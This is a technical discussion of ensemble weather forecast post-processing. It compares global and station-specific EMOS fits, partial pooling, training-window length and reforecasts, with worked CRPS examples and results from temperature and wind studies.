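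A global fit assumes that the relation between ensemble and observation is the same everywhere. If the ensemble has a mean of 3 °C and a variance of 1 °C² at both a frost hollow and the ridge above it, both get the same forecast distribution. The fit also weights every case equally, so regions with many stations influence the coefficients more than regions with few.

A station-specific fit allows any difference between stations, but it ignores the records of all other stations, even those of a neighbour with nearly the same errors. It assumes that the station's own record is long enough, and its errors stable enough, to estimate the correction for the next forecast. Baran and Lakatos expect a global fit to suit regions with uniform weather and a station-specific fit to suit mountains and coasts.

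A fair comparison of the two fits needs cases from outside the training data. A station-specific fit could use the global coefficients at every station, so its lowest average CRPS on the training cases is never higher than that of the global fit. This would be true even if all stations had identical error characteristics, because separate coefficients also adapt to chance errors.

### Coefficients, training cases and computing time

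With $S$ stations, the standard model has 4 coefficients in a global fit and $4S$ in a station-specific fit, both estimated from the same data. The following counts are for Rasp and Lerch's temperature forecasts in Germany and Lerch and Baran's wind speed forecasts across Europe and North Africa. The wind speed counts assume no missing observations.

| Data | Fit | Coefficients | Training cases | Cases per coefficient |
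|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 537 stations, 1 year | Global | 4 | 180,849 | 45,212 |
| | Station-specific | 2,148 | 180,849 | 84 |
| Temperature, 537 stations, 9 years | Global | 4 | 1,626,724 | 406,681 |
| | Station-specific | 2,148 | 1,626,724 | 757 |
| Wind speed, 1,738 stations, 80 days | Global | 15 | 139,040 | 9,269 |
| | Station-specific | 26,070 | 139,040 | 5 |

The wind speed model has 15 coefficients because its 52 ensemble members, which come from several model versions, form twelve groups with separate weights. Lerch and Baran could not fit this model station by station because the numerical search failed to converge or produced errors. A version with 11 coefficients also failed. The search mostly worked for a version with four coefficients, which has a single weight for the ensemble mean, but about 0.1% of the forecast cases still had unusable estimates, such as a scale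 parameter of zero. Lerch and Baran replaced these with the estimates from preceding cases. The global fits had no such problems.

Computing time is a smaller obstacle. One pass through the data takes about as long for many small fits as for one large fit, but every station needs its own search for the best parameters. On a laptop, Rasp and Lerch ran either fit in less than a minute with one year of data. With nine years, the global fit still took less than a minute and the station-specific fit took one minute.

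They estimated the coefficients only once, whereas many forecasters refit every day. For the 8,726 stations and 262 test days in Baran and Lakatos's study, daily refitting requires 262 global fits or about 2.3 million station-specific fits for each lead time. The station-specific fits do not depend on each other, so they can run in parallel.

### How differences in bias become forecast variance

Suppose a global fit removes the average bias across three stations but leaves biases of +2, 0 and −2 °C at the individual stations. Biases of this size are realistic. At ECMWF's fixed rate of 5.5 °C per kilometre, a height difference of about 360 m between the model surface and the station is enough to cause a 2 °C bias, and Rasp and Lerch did not adjust their interpolated forecasts for height.

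At each station, let the errors vary around the bias with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of $v=1.5$ °C. To keep the example simple, the ensemble variance is the same every day. The global fit then has to describe all errors with one normal distribution centred on zero. The variance of the pooled errors is the variance within stations plus the variance of the biases:

$$\sigma^2=1.5^2+\frac{2^2+0^2+(-2)^2}{3}=2.25+2.67=4.92,\qquad \sigma=2.22\ ^\circ\mathrm{C}.$$

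More than half of this variance comes from differences between stations. That part would be uncertainty only for someone who did not know which station the forecast was for.

The expected CRPS follows from the form $E|X-y|-\tfrac12E|X-X'|$. At a station with bias $\beta$, the difference between a draw from the forecast and the observation is normal with mean $\beta$ and variance $s^2=\sigma^2+v^2$. Its mean absolute value has an exact formula, and for a normal forecast the subtracted term is $\sigma/\sqrt\pi$, so

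$$E[\mathrm{CRPS}]=\beta\Big[2\Phi\Big(\frac{\beta}{s}\Big)-1\Big]+2s\,\varphi\Big(\frac{\beta}{s}\Big)-\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt\pi}.$$

Here $s=\sqrt{4.92+2.25}=2.68$ °C and $\sigma/\sqrt\pi=1.251$ °C. With perfectly known station-specific coefficients, $\beta=0$ and $\sigma=v$, and the formula reduces to $v/\sqrt\pi=0.846$ °C.

| Remaining bias (°C) | Mean distance from forecast draw to observation (°C) | Expected CRPS, global (°C) | Expected CRPS, station-specific (°C) |
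|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 2.706 | 1.455 | 0.846 |
| 0 | 2.136 | 0.885 | 0.846 |
| −2 | 2.706 | 1.455 | 0.846 |
| Average | 2.516 | 1.265 | 0.846 |

The global fit's expected CRPS is 49% higher. Its forecasts at the two biased stations are off-centre and too wide. Even at the unbiased station, the score is about 5% worse than it could be, because the other stations' biases widen the forecast. Coverage pooled over all three stations would still look nearly right.

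Maximum likelihood gives a standard deviation of 2.22 °C, which matches the pooled variance. Minimum CRPS estimation would give a wider value, 2.30 °C, because these pooled errors have lighter tails than a normal distribution. The expected CRPS would then be 1.264 °C, the lowest possible for any width, so adjusting the width does not solve the problem.

If there are many stations and their biases are normally distributed with standard deviation $\tau$, the pooled errors are exactly normal. The expected CRPS of the global fit is then $\sqrt{v^2+\tau^2}/\sqrt\pi$, which exceeds the ideal score by a factor of $\sqrt{1+\tau^2/v^2}$. For $v=1.5$ °C, the global fit's score is 5% worse than the ideal when $\tau$ is 0.5 °C, 20% worse at 1 °C and 67% worse at 2 °C.

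In the full EMOS model, the constant $c$ absorbs most of the additional variance, so the forecast width varies less from day to day in relative terms. Suppose the correct coefficients at each station are $c=0.75$ and $d=1.5$. If the ensemble variance is 0.5 on one day and 2 on another, the forecast standard deviation should rise by 58%, from 1.22 to 1.94 °C. If the global fit adds 2.67 to $c$, the forecast is too wide on both days, and its standard deviation rises by only 24%, from 2.04 to 2.53 °C.

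The slope $b$ can also be wrong, because a global fit estimates it from differences between stations as well as from changes over time. Take three stations with average ensemble means of 5, 10 and 15 °C and biases of −2, 0 and +2 °C. At each station, a forecast that is 1 °C higher goes with an observation that is 1 °C higher on average, so the correct slope is 1. If the ensemble mean varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 5 °C, a least-squares fit to the pooled data has a slope of

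$$1-\frac{6.67}{25+16.67}=0.84,$$

where 6.67 is the covariance between bias and average ensemble mean, and 16.67 is the variance of those averages. When the ensemble mean at a station is 10 °C above its usual value, the corrected forecast rises by only 8.4 °C.

Differences in error size between stations raise the average CRPS less than differences in bias do. If half the stations have an error standard deviation of 1 °C and the other half 2 °C, with no bias anywhere, using a global standard deviation of 1.58 °C makes the average CRPS only 3% worse than using each station's own value. The probabilities at individual stations can still be badly wrong.

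### When a separate correction pays

So far, we have assumed perfect station-specific coefficients, but in practice they are estimated from a limited record. The average error over $n$ independent days estimates a station's bias with an error variance of $v^2/n$. For $v=1.5$ °C and $n=30$, this variance is $2.25/30=0.075$ °C², which gives a standard error of 0.27 °C.

A global fit instead leaves each station's departure from the average bias uncorrected. The mean square of those departures is $\tau^2$, the variance of bias between stations. (The global average itself has almost no sampling error if there are many stations with independent errors.) A separate correction therefore gives a lower mean squared error when

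$$\tau^2>\frac{v^2}{n}\qquad\text{or, equivalently,}\qquad n>\frac{v^2}{\tau^2}.$$

With 30 days of data, correcting each station separately improves forecasts on average if the standard deviation of the biases across stations is more than 0.27 °C. The same improvement requires more than 9 days of data if that standard deviation is 0.5 °C, and more than 225 days if it is 0.1 °C. In the three-station example, $v^2/\tau^2$ is 0.84, so a correction based on a single day's error would on average be better than no separate correction.

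The choice between the two fits matters little close to the threshold. With a 30-day record and biases that differ by 0.27 °C, both have an expected CRPS only 1.7% above the ideal, provided that the forecast variance includes the error in the centre. A longer record reduces the loss from correcting each station separately, but not the loss from ignoring a large bias.

The break-even rule applies to an average over stations. Although a station with a typical bias gains nothing from its own correction, one with an unusual bias can gain a great deal, even if the network's $\tau$ is below the threshold.

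### Correlated days and additional coefficients

Forecast errors on successive days are often similar, because a weather pattern can last for several days. If the correlation between errors is $\rho$ from one day to the next and falls geometrically after that, the error variance of a long average is about $(1+\rho)/(1-\rho)$ times what it would be if the errors were independent. For $\rho=0.5$ the factor is 3, so 30 days contain about as much information as 10 independent days, and the threshold for separate correction rises from 0.27 to 0.47 °C.

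Correlation between stations has the opposite effect and lowers the break-even threshold. When a front arrives late, the forecast may be wrong at every station in the region. Averaging over stations does not remove this shared error, so it affects the global estimate as much as the station's own. If a share $r$ of the error variance is common to all stations, the break-even condition becomes $\tau^2>(1-r)\,v^2/n$. With 30 independent days and $r=0.5$, the threshold for $\tau$ falls to 0.19 °C.

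Every additional coefficient must also be estimated from the station's record. In ordinary regression, estimating $p$ coefficients for the forecast centre adds about $p\,v^2/n$ to the error variance of new forecasts. With 30 days of data, a separate intercept and slope therefore improve the forecasts only if the global forecast centre typically differs from the best possible one for the station by more than $\sqrt{2\times0.075}=0.39$ °C, whether because of the intercept or the slope. A model with 13 coefficients for the centre, as many as in Lerch and Baran's largest version, would need differences of 1 °C or more.

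Errors in the variance coefficients degrade the forecast less. A standard deviation estimated from 30 independent errors is typically wrong by about 13%, but this raises the expected CRPS by only about 0.4%, compared with 1.7% for the error in the estimated bias. Estimating $d$ separately is harder because it requires enough days with unusually large and unusually small ensemble variance at the station.

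Short records also make the forecasts too narrow. Coefficients fit their training data better than new data, so the training errors underestimate the forecast variance. With two coefficients for the centre and 30 days, a maximum likelihood fit gives an average variance of about $2.25\times(1-2/30)=2.1$, while errors on new data have a variance of about $2.25\times(1+2/30)=2.4$. The forecast standard deviation is therefore about 6% too small. In a global fit with thousands of cases, this effect is negligible.

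### A weighted compromise

A forecaster does not have to choose one estimate or the other. Let $\hat\beta_s$ be the bias estimated from the station's own record and $\bar\beta$ the average bias of all stations. A weighted estimate is

$$\tilde\beta_s=w\,\hat\beta_s+(1-w)\,\bar\beta.$$

If the sampling error of $\hat\beta_s$ is independent of the station's true bias, and $\bar\beta$ is practically exact, the mean squared error is

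$$w^2\,\frac{v^2}{n}+(1-w)^2\,\tau^2.$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $w$ to zero gives $w\,v^2/n=(1-w)\,\tau^2$, and therefore

$$w=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+v^2/n}=\frac{n}{n+v^2/\tau^2}.$$

A weighted average of the global and station-specific estimates gives more weight to the station's own estimate when its record is longer or when bias varies more between stations. At the break-even point, where the two estimates have equal mean squared error, each gets a weight of one half, and the weighted average has half the mean squared error of either alone. For other record lengths, it is at least as good on average as the better of the two.

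The following values assume $v=1.5$ °C, $\tau=0.5$ °C, normally distributed biases, independent days and a forecast variance that includes the remaining error in the centre. Perfect station-specific coefficients would give a score of 0.846 °C.

| Days $n$ | Weight $w$ | CRPS, global (°C) | CRPS, station-specific (°C) | CRPS, compromise (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.892 | 0.927 | 0.876 |
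| 9 | 0.50 | 0.892 | 0.892 | 0.869 |
| 30 | 0.77 | 0.892 | 0.860 | 0.857 |
| 365 | 0.98 | 0.892 | 0.847 | 0.847 |

The compromise between a station's own estimate and the global average helps most when the station's record is short. After a year, the station's own estimate is so precise that the global average adds almost nothing.

To calculate the weight, a forecaster needs $\tau^2$. The variance of the estimated biases is larger, about $\tau^2+v^2/n$, because it includes sampling error. If the biases estimated from 30 days have a variance of 0.325 across the network, subtracting the sampling variance of 0.075 leaves $\tau^2=0.25$. A station whose estimated bias is 1.2 °C above the average would then get a correction 0.92 °C above the average. If the subtraction gives a negative number, there are no measurable differences in bias, and $w$ should be zero.

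Statisticians call this shrinkage or partial pooling. *An Introduction to Inductive Statistical Inference* (2018) explains that partial pooling fits the data within each group less well but predicts new data more reliably. However, this gain is an average over stations. If a station's true bias differs from the average by 2 °C and only 5 days are available, the weight of 0.36 leaves about 1.3 °C of that difference uncorrected, and the station's own estimate would be better despite its large sampling error.

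The same method works for the other coefficients, but giving $a$ and $b$ different weights can shift the forecast centre, because errors in the two estimates compensate for each other. Using one weight for both, or subtracting the station's average from the ensemble mean before fitting, is safer.

Siegert, Hooper and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial forecast postprocessing*, apply a related method to forecasts on a grid. They estimate the coefficients separately at every grid point by maximum likelihood, then smooth these estimates with a statistical model of how the coefficients vary in space. This moves each estimate towards nearby ones instead of towards a single average. The method works for several regressions, including EMOS with a normal distribution. In their tests on temperature and precipitation, it consistently improved accuracy, calibration and probabilistic skill.

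### Software options

The UK Met Office's post-processing software, IMPROVER, can run either fit. By default (`point_by_point=False`), it estimates one set of coefficients from all points. With `point_by_point=True`, it calculates a separate starting guess and runs a separate minimisation for each point. According to the documentation, this option uses a lot of memory and is unsuitable for gridded data. A version for station tables has the same setting and also lets users choose the number of training days and add a fixed predictor.

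Two other defaults matter for a station-specific fit. IMPROVER stops the search when the CRPS changes by no more than 0.02 over several iterations, a tolerance larger than some of the differences in the table above. If the search hasn't converged after 1,000 iterations, IMPROVER uses the coefficients it has and issues a warning, which is easy to miss when there are thousands of stations.

The R package ensembleMOS has no such switch. According to its manual, Yuen, Baran and colleagues (2018), *Ensemble Model Output Statistics*, the function `ensembleMOSnormal` selects training data by date and produces one set of coefficients for each forecast date. If the data contain many stations, the result is a global fit. For a station-specific fit, the user has to call the function separately on each station's data. The related function `fitMOSnormal` fits whatever training set the user supplies and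 ignores the dates. Users can also set the starting values, so they can start each station's fit from the global coefficients.

Another R package, crch, documented as *Censored and Truncated Regression with Conditional Heteroscedasticy*, is a general regression tool. The user writes a formula with one group of predictors for the forecast centre and another for its spread. Fitting this formula to all rows gives a global fit, and the `subset` argument restricts the fit to one station. Adding the station as a categorical predictor for the centre gives each station its own intercept and leaves the other coefficients shared. If the station also interacts with every predictor in both parts of the formula, all coefficients become station-specific.

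By default, crch uses maximum likelihood and models the logarithm of the standard deviation. Reproducing the original EMOS model requires `type="crps"` and `link.scale="quadratic"`, with the ensemble variance as the predictor for the spread. None of the three programs has a setting for the weighted compromise, so users have to calculate it from the separate estimates. But crch accepts a weight for each training case, so a station's own record can count for more than the data from other stations.

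## Choosing the training window

A longer training window gives a fit more cases, but the added cases are older. They come from other seasons, and sometimes from an earlier version of the weather model, when the errors were different. The best length depends partly on how many cases each day adds. One more day adds a single case to a station-specific fit but can add hundreds to a global fit.

### The cost of old data

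Suppose that the bias drifts by $g$ °C per day as the seasons change. The average error over the last $n$ days then describes the bias of about $n/2$ days ago, which differs from today's by $gn/2$. Sampling error adds a variance of $q/n$, where $q$ is the error variance of an estimate from a single day's data. The mean squared error of the estimated bias is

$$\frac{q}{n}+\Big(\frac{gn}{2}\Big)^2,\qquad\text{with its minimum at}\qquad n=\Big(\frac{2q}{g^2}\Big)^{1/3}.$$

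If the error standard deviation is 1.5 °C and the drift is 0.01 °C per day (about 1 °C per season), a single station with independent days has $q=1.5^2=2.25$ and a best window of 36 days. For a global fit to 500 stations with independent errors, $q$ would be 500 times smaller and the best window less than 5 days. But stations share the same weather, and if 20% of the error variance is common to all of them, $q$ is about 0.45 and the best window is 21 days.

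The cube root keeps the two window lengths fairly close, even though the numbers of cases differ greatly. It also makes the exact choice of window less important. For the single station, any window from 20 to 60 days gives an expected CRPS within 1% of the best. Additional coefficients and correlation between successive days both increase $q$, so they lengthen the best window.

If the regression includes the seasonal cycle, the drift mostly disappears. Old data then do little harm until the weather model changes, so the best window can be much longer.

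### Tests of windows up to 80 days

Gneiting and colleagues tested every window from 19 to 62 days with their global fit for sea-level pressure. The error of the central forecast fell sharply as the window grew to 30 days, stayed about the same up to 45 days and then rose slowly, presumably because of seasonal changes in the bias. The CRPS followed a similar pattern. Windows shorter than 30 days produced prediction intervals that were too narrow, while those of 30 to 60 days had nearly correct coverage. The 40-day window they chose for pressure also worked well for temperature.

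A likely reason for the narrow intervals is that 19 days contain only a few distinct weather patterns, which affect many stations at once. A shortage of cases cannot be the whole reason, because even 19 days supplied about 3,000 pressure observations for eight coefficients. Adding stations does not add weather patterns, so a global fit still needs several weeks of data. Lerch and Baran had 1,738 stations and still got their best global fit for wind speed with an 80-day window.

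Schuhen, Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting (2012), in *Ensemble model output statistics for wind vectors*, tested training windows for global and station-specific fits. They used 48-hour forecasts of wind speed and direction from a later, eight-member version of the University of Washington ensemble. For the global fit, accuracy in 2007 varied by less than 0.5% between windows of 25 and 60 days. They chose 30 days for the global fit and 40 days for the station-specific one, but any length from 20 to 80 days worked well.

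So few days were enough for a station-specific fit because the regression had few coefficients, two for the mean and two for the variance of each of the two wind components. The correlation between the components also needed several coefficients, but Schuhen and colleagues estimated those once, from the whole of 2007.

### Windows of one to five years

A longer archive allows tests of much longer windows. Hemri, Scheuerer and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in the predictive performance of raw ensemble weather forecasts*, applied station-specific EMOS to ECMWF forecasts of temperature, daily precipitation and wind speed at stations around the world. For each forecast, they minimised the CRPS over the $n$ days before its start.

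In a calibration study from the same project, Richardson reports that the values of $n$ that worked best at a sample of European stations were 365 days for wind speed, 720 days for temperature and 1,816 days (nearly five years) for precipitation and cloud cover. Precipitation may need the longest window because dry days provide little information about the amounts on wet days. The best windows could differ outside Europe.

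All three lengths are close to a whole number of years, so each season has about equal weight in the training data. A plain average over a year would still leave the seasonal part of the bias uncorrected. In the example with a standard deviation of 1.5 °C, a bias that varies by 1 °C either side of its annual mean would raise the expected CRPS by about 11%. For temperature, the ECMWF team avoided this by fitting one curve, made of sines and cosines, to the observations and another to the forecasts. The regression then related the observations' departures from their curve to the forecasts' departures from theirs.

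The temperature model had five coefficients per station, three for the centre and two for the variance. It performed best with a 720-day window. This doesn't contradict the 40 days that Schuhen and colleagues chose, because they compared much shorter windows and had no seasonal curve. Windows of several years almost always include upgrades to the weather model, but in the ECMWF tests the benefit of more data outweighed this disadvantage.

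### Using the same season in earlier years

A forecaster with several years of data can also choose training days by season instead of using all recent days. The options below include reforecasts, which a weather service produces by running its current model for past dates.

| Training data | Cases per station | Adaptation to the season | Data from the old model after an upgrade |
|---|---|---|---|
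| Last 40 days | 40 | Lags by about 20 days | Gone after 40 days |
| Last 720 days | 720 | Needs a seasonal curve | Gone after two years |
| Last 40 days and the same season in up to four earlier years | More than 300 | Close match | Gone after about four years |
| Four full years with seasonal coefficients | 1,461 | Coefficients change with the date | Remain until a new fit excludes them |
| Weekly reforecasts for 20 years, five dates nearest today's | 100 | Close match | None |

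*Remember the past* (Lang, Lerch and colleagues, 2020) compares four training schemes for station-specific temperature forecasts. It uses 15 stations in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, five each in the plains, the Alpine foreland and the mountains. The forecasts came from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble at lead times from 12 to 72 hours.

Their reference was a rolling 40-day window. One alternative added an 81-day period, centred on the same calendar date, from each earlier year within the previous four. Another, the smooth model, used four full years and let every coefficient change with the day of the year:

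$$\mu=\beta_0+f_0(\text{day})+\big(\beta_1+f_1(\text{day})\big)\,\bar x,$$
$$\log\sigma=\gamma_0+g_0(\text{day})+\big(\gamma_1+g_1(\text{day})\big)\,S.$$

Here $S$ is the ensemble standard deviation. The functions $f_0$, $f_1$, $g_0$ and $g_1$ are cyclic splines, smooth curves whose end in December joins their start in January. If $f_1$ is zero and $f_0$ is +0.5 °C in mid-January and −0.5 °C in mid-July, the same ensemble mean gives a forecast centre 1 °C higher in mid-January than in mid-July. Data from one date affect the coefficients for nearby dates, but January data have little effect on the July coefficients.

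The last scheme kept the 40-day window but limited how quickly the coefficients could change. Each day, the search started from the previous day's coefficients and stopped after one step.

Both multi-year schemes improved the CRPS by about 3–5% in the median compared with the 40-day window. Stopping the search after one step gave only small gains in the plains and foreland and made forecasts worse in the mountains.

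The coefficients explain much of the difference. At Innsbruck, in the Alps, they had a clear seasonal cycle under every scheme, but the 40-day window added large outliers, especially in the coefficients for the spread. In Hamburg, on the North German Plain, the slope on the ensemble mean was close to 1 all year. The multi-year coefficients there hardly changed with the season, while those from the 40-day window fluctuated strongly without a clear seasonal pattern, so most of their changes were noise.

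*Bivariate Gaussian models for wind vectors in a distributional regression framework* (2019) uses the same kind of seasonal coefficients for wind. These coefficients are necessary when the bias or the slope varies over the year, but a model may not need them if its predictors already account for that variation.

Lang and colleagues also examined what happens when the weather model changes. In March 2016, ECMWF increased the resolution of its ensemble, which altered the height of the model terrain and therefore the temperature bias at many stations. For the two years after the change, the smooth model used only training data from the old version. Both multi-year schemes still did better than the 40-day window in the plains and foreland, but no longer did so at the mountain stations.

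A further test covered March 2018 to March 2019, when the smooth model's four training years included two from each version. The advantage in the mountains returned to about its earlier level. Lang and colleagues conclude that a rolling window may be good enough with less than a year of data, and that multi-year training is better with a longer record. Their evidence comes from one upgrade and only 15 stations, and doesn't apply directly to global fits, which have less sampling noise to remove.

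### Reforecasts

Reforecasts provide many years of training data without mixing model versions. Gneiting explains that a forecaster calibrating a forecast for mid-June 2013 could add reforecasts for every June since 1980, with the observations from those dates.

In the ECMWF temperature studies that Gneiting reviews, reforecasts brought little improvement over a 30-day rolling window at lead times of up to three days, but large gains at longer lead times. This is plausible because forecast errors grow with lead time, so the same number of cases gives a less precise estimate of the bias. For precipitation, reforecasts helped at all lead times, especially for heavy rain. For the probability of more than 10 mm in 12 hours, two-day forecasts calibrated with reforecasts were as good as half-day forecasts calibrated with the 30-day window.

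In Richardson's study, by contrast, reforecasts and a rolling window gave about equally good temperature forecasts at European stations in winter 2013–14, with no significant difference at any lead time from one to ten days. Combining the two did not significantly improve the forecasts overall. The rolling window was probably much longer than 30 days, since the team had found 720 days best for temperature. Much of the benefit of reforecasts in the earlier studies may therefore have come from having more data rather than from using a single model version.

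Reforecasts take a lot of computing power, so weather services run them less often and with fewer members than their operational forecasts. Experiments with 15-member reforecasts for the autumns of 1982 to 2001 showed that running them daily instead of weekly helped little, and that extra years helped more than extra members. ECMWF chose to run five members once a week, covering the past 20 years. At the time of Richardson's study, it planned to increase this to 11 members twice a week.

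A small reforecast ensemble tends to bias the variance coefficients because its variance is a noisy predictor. If the members follow a normal distribution, the relative standard error of their variance is $\sqrt{2/(m-1)}$, which is 71% for 5 members, 45% for 11 and 20% for 50. This noise flattens the regression slope, so five-member reforecasts tend to give a $d$ that is too small for the 50-member forecast. The slope on the ensemble mean also tends to be too small, but by less. Gneiting mentions regression calibration, a statistical correction for noisy predictors, as one remedy. Running fewer reforecast dates with the full number of members would avoid the need for this correction.

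### Failures caused by short or broken records

With few training cases, the numerical search may not converge. A model with fewer coefficients helps, as it did for Lerch and Baran. Schuhen and colleagues shortened the search by estimating the coefficients for the centre with ordinary least squares, which has an exact solution. Only the variance coefficients then needed a numerical search, which started from the previous day's estimates. If a search still fails, forecasters can use the last valid coefficients or those of a global fit.

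Short records can also produce a variance coefficient $d$ of zero by chance. If the forecast variance is about $\sigma^2$ and the ensemble variance has a standard deviation of $s$ from day to day, the standard error of $d$ over $n$ independent days is roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt2\,\sigma^2}{s\sqrt n}.$$

With $\sigma^2=2.25$, $s=0.5$ and 40 days, the standard error of the estimated $d$ is 1.0. If the true $d$ is 1.5, about 7% of fits would give a negative value, which the constraint sets to zero. If the true $d$ is 0.5, about 30% would. With 360 days, the standard error falls to 0.34. If no more data are available, a forecaster can take $d$ from a global fit and estimate only $c$ from the station's record. If the estimated $d$ stays at zero with a long record and several starting values, a constant variance is reasonable.

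Short windows produce intervals that are too narrow. A forecaster can correct this by multiplying the forecast variance by about $(n+p)/(n-p)$, where $n$ is the number of training days and $p$ is the number of coefficients for the centre. With $n=40$ and $p=2$, the forecast standard deviation increases by 5%. If the days are correlated, so that 40 of them hold only as much information as 13 independent days, it should increase by about 17%. The forecaster can check whether the correction is large enough by measuring coverage on days outside the training data.

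Missing data can make a training window reach further back than its stated length suggests. Schuhen and colleagues leave missing cases out of the global fit, while their station-specific fit goes back until it has 40 days with data. In the 2005 study, a "40-day" window for a forecast from 30 June began with a forecast from 15 April, so it spanned 75 calendar days. A station that reports on two days out of three needs 60 calendar days to supply 40 cases. It is therefore sensible to set a maximum age as well as a minimum number of cases, and to use global coefficients when a station cannot meet both. Published window lengths may be too optimistic for stations with poor records, because Richardson's study excluded stations with suspicious data or many missing values, and Schuhen and colleagues removed dates and locations with missing data.

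Moving an instrument changes the station's bias abruptly. Thirty days after a move, a 40-day average reflects 75% of the change and a 720-day average only 4%. The remedy is to treat the station as new, starting its coefficients from the global fit and moving them towards the station's own estimates as data from the new site accumulate. The old record is still useful if the change is small, and the break-even rule for separate corrections gives an approximate limit. With 30 days from the new site and an error standard deviation of 1.5 °C, discarding a long old record reduces the expected error if the bias has changed by more than 0.27 °C. Station histories should record moves, but a sudden shift in the errors at one station and not at its neighbours also suggests a move.

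A shift at many stations on the same day points to a model upgrade instead. Richardson reports periods when calibration worsened a larger share of the precipitation and cloud forecasts, and suggests model changes as a possible cause. Upgrades can affect the spread as well as the bias. In May 2026, for instance, ECMWF cut the ensemble spread for wind by 15%, which lowered the ensemble variance by 28%. The coefficient $d$ would have to rise by 38% to keep the term $dS^2$ at its previous size, and an estimate from a window of a year or more would take months to adjust. Reforecasts with the new model solve this problem if they are available before the upgrade. Otherwise, a forecaster can keep the slope estimated from the long record and re-estimate the intercept and the variance coefficients from data since the upgrade, pooling stations until each has enough cases of its own.

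## What direct comparisons have found

In direct comparisons at stations with their own records, separate coefficients for each station have given better average scores than shared ones. The improvement in mean CRPS ranges from 3% for wind speed in the Pacific Northwest to 28% for wind speed in Germany. Part of that range is due to differences in weather model, station network and training window between the tests.

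### Wind in the Pacific Northwest

Thorarinsdottir and Gneiting tried both a global and a station-specific fit on 48-hour forecasts of maximum wind speed from the University of Washington ensemble. Scheuerer and Möller (2015), in *Probabilistic Wind Speed Forecasting on a Grid Based on Ensemble Model Output*, report that the station-specific fit did better because it could adapt to local conditions. Schuhen and colleagues later applied the same truncated normal model to 2008 wind speeds, alongside their own model for wind vectors, whose west–east and south–north components give both speed and direction.

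The ensemble had eight members on a 12 km grid. The test covered 79 stations on 291 days, with 19,282 pairs of forecasts and observations. The training windows were 30 days for the global fit and 40 days for the station-specific one.

To score the vector forecasts, Schuhen and colleagues used the energy score, which extends the CRPS to two dimensions:

$$\mathrm{ES}(F,y)=E\lVert X-y\rVert-\tfrac12\,E\lVert X-X'\rVert.$$

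It has the same form as the CRPS, but $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the distance between two points in the plane. The table also shows the average distance between the forecast median and the observation. All values are in m/s.

| Forecast | Measure | Raw ensemble | Global fit | Station-specific fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind vectors, all stations | Energy score | 2.47 | 2.01 | 1.87 |
| | Error of the median | 3.01 | 2.80 | 2.61 |
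| Wind speed, truncated normal model | CRPS | 1.34 | 1.11 | 1.08 |
| | Error of the median | 1.68 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| Wind speed, from the vector forecasts | CRPS | 1.34 | 1.15 | 1.07 |
| | Error of the median | 1.68 | 1.63 | 1.51 |
| Wind vectors, Sea-Tac Airport | Energy score | 2.25 | 2.06 | 1.94 |
| | Error of the median | 2.77 | 2.90 | 2.74 |

Using separate coefficients for each station, rather than one global set, lowered the energy score of wind vector forecasts by 7% with one method and by 5% to 7% with three others. For wind speed, the advantage was 3% with the truncated normal model and 7% with speeds calculated from the vector forecasts. The size of the advantage therefore depends on the regression model, even for the same stations and days.

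A wind forecast for Seattle–Tacoma Airport, valid at 00 UTC on 20 October 2008, shows how much the two fits can differ. The variance of the west–east component was 1.99 m²/s² with the station-specific fit and 3.87 m²/s² with the global fit, which made the global forecast's standard deviation 39% larger (1.97 versus 1.41 m/s). The south–north variances were much closer, at 4.00 and 4.31 m²/s².

The two forecasts also had different centres for the west–east component, 0.84 m/s for the station-specific forecast and 0.11 m/s for the global one. The observed value was 1.45 m/s. For this component alone, the CRPS formula for a normal distribution gives 0.43 m/s for the station-specific forecast and 0.81 m/s for the global one.

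The station-specific fit also had the better energy score at Sea-Tac over the whole year, so its advantage was not limited to one forecast. The global fit's central forecast there was even worse than the raw ensemble's, with an error of 2.90 m/s instead of 2.77 m/s. The raw forecasts for Sea-Tac had no recognisable bias, so a correction that suited the average station introduced an error at this one.

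Averages over the region did not show this problem. Schuhen and colleagues measured calibration with the reliability index, which adds up the differences between the observed rank frequencies and those of a flat histogram. Over all stations, both fits had an index of 0.03, close to the ideal value of zero. At Sea-Tac, the index was 0.24 for the global fit and 0.09 for the station-specific one. The Sea-Tac values are noisy because they come from fewer than 300 days, but the pooled value clearly did not describe calibration at this station.

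### Temperature in Germany

Rasp and Lerch tested 48-hour temperature forecasts from ECMWF's 50-member ensemble. They estimated the coefficients from 537 stations and tested them on 182,218 cases from 2016, when 499 of the stations had data. The mean CRPS was as follows:

| Training period | Raw ensemble (°C) | Global fit (°C) | Station-specific fit (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1.16 | 1.01 | 0.90 |
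| 2007–2015 | 1.16 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The station-specific fit scored 11% better than the global fit with one year of training data and 10% better with nine. Eight more years hardly changed either score, so one year was enough to estimate four coefficients per station. Rolling windows helped only marginally. Training on the same season in all earlier years improved the station-specific score to 0.88 °C but did not help the global fit.

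The difference between the two scores roughly indicates how much the stations' biases vary. If the biases are normally distributed and explain the whole difference, the ratio of the scores is $\sqrt{1+\tau^2/v^2}$, where $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the biases and $v$ that of the remaining errors. A station-specific score of 0.90 °C corresponds to $v=0.90\sqrt\pi=1.60$ °C, and the ratio of 1.01 to 0.90 then gives $\tau=0.81$ °C. At ECMWF's fixed rate of 5.5 °C per kilometre, a height error of 150 m would cause a bias of this size.

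Such height errors are likely in these data. The forecasts came from an archive with a 0.5° grid, about 35 by 55 km over Germany, and Rasp and Lerch did not correct for height. The coarse grid and the lack of a height correction both favour the station-specific fit, so its advantage could be smaller with a finer grid and a height correction.

### Bias and spread in a newer German test

Lakatos (2026), in *Statistical versus machine learning-based spatial interpolation of post-processed ensemble weather forecasts*, compares the fits for temperature and wind speed, again with 48-hour ECMWF forecasts on a 0.5° grid. The training data came from 69 temperature stations and 129 wind stations in Germany. For temperature, the global fits used the last 30 days and the station-specific fits used 450 days. For wind speed, they used 35 and 60 days. The test covered March to December 2016 for temperature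 and all of 2016 for wind speed.

| Measure | Temperature: raw | Global | Station-specific | Wind speed: raw | Global | Station-specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CRPS (°C or m/s) | 1.141 | 0.992 | 0.858 | 0.986 | 0.865 | 0.625 |
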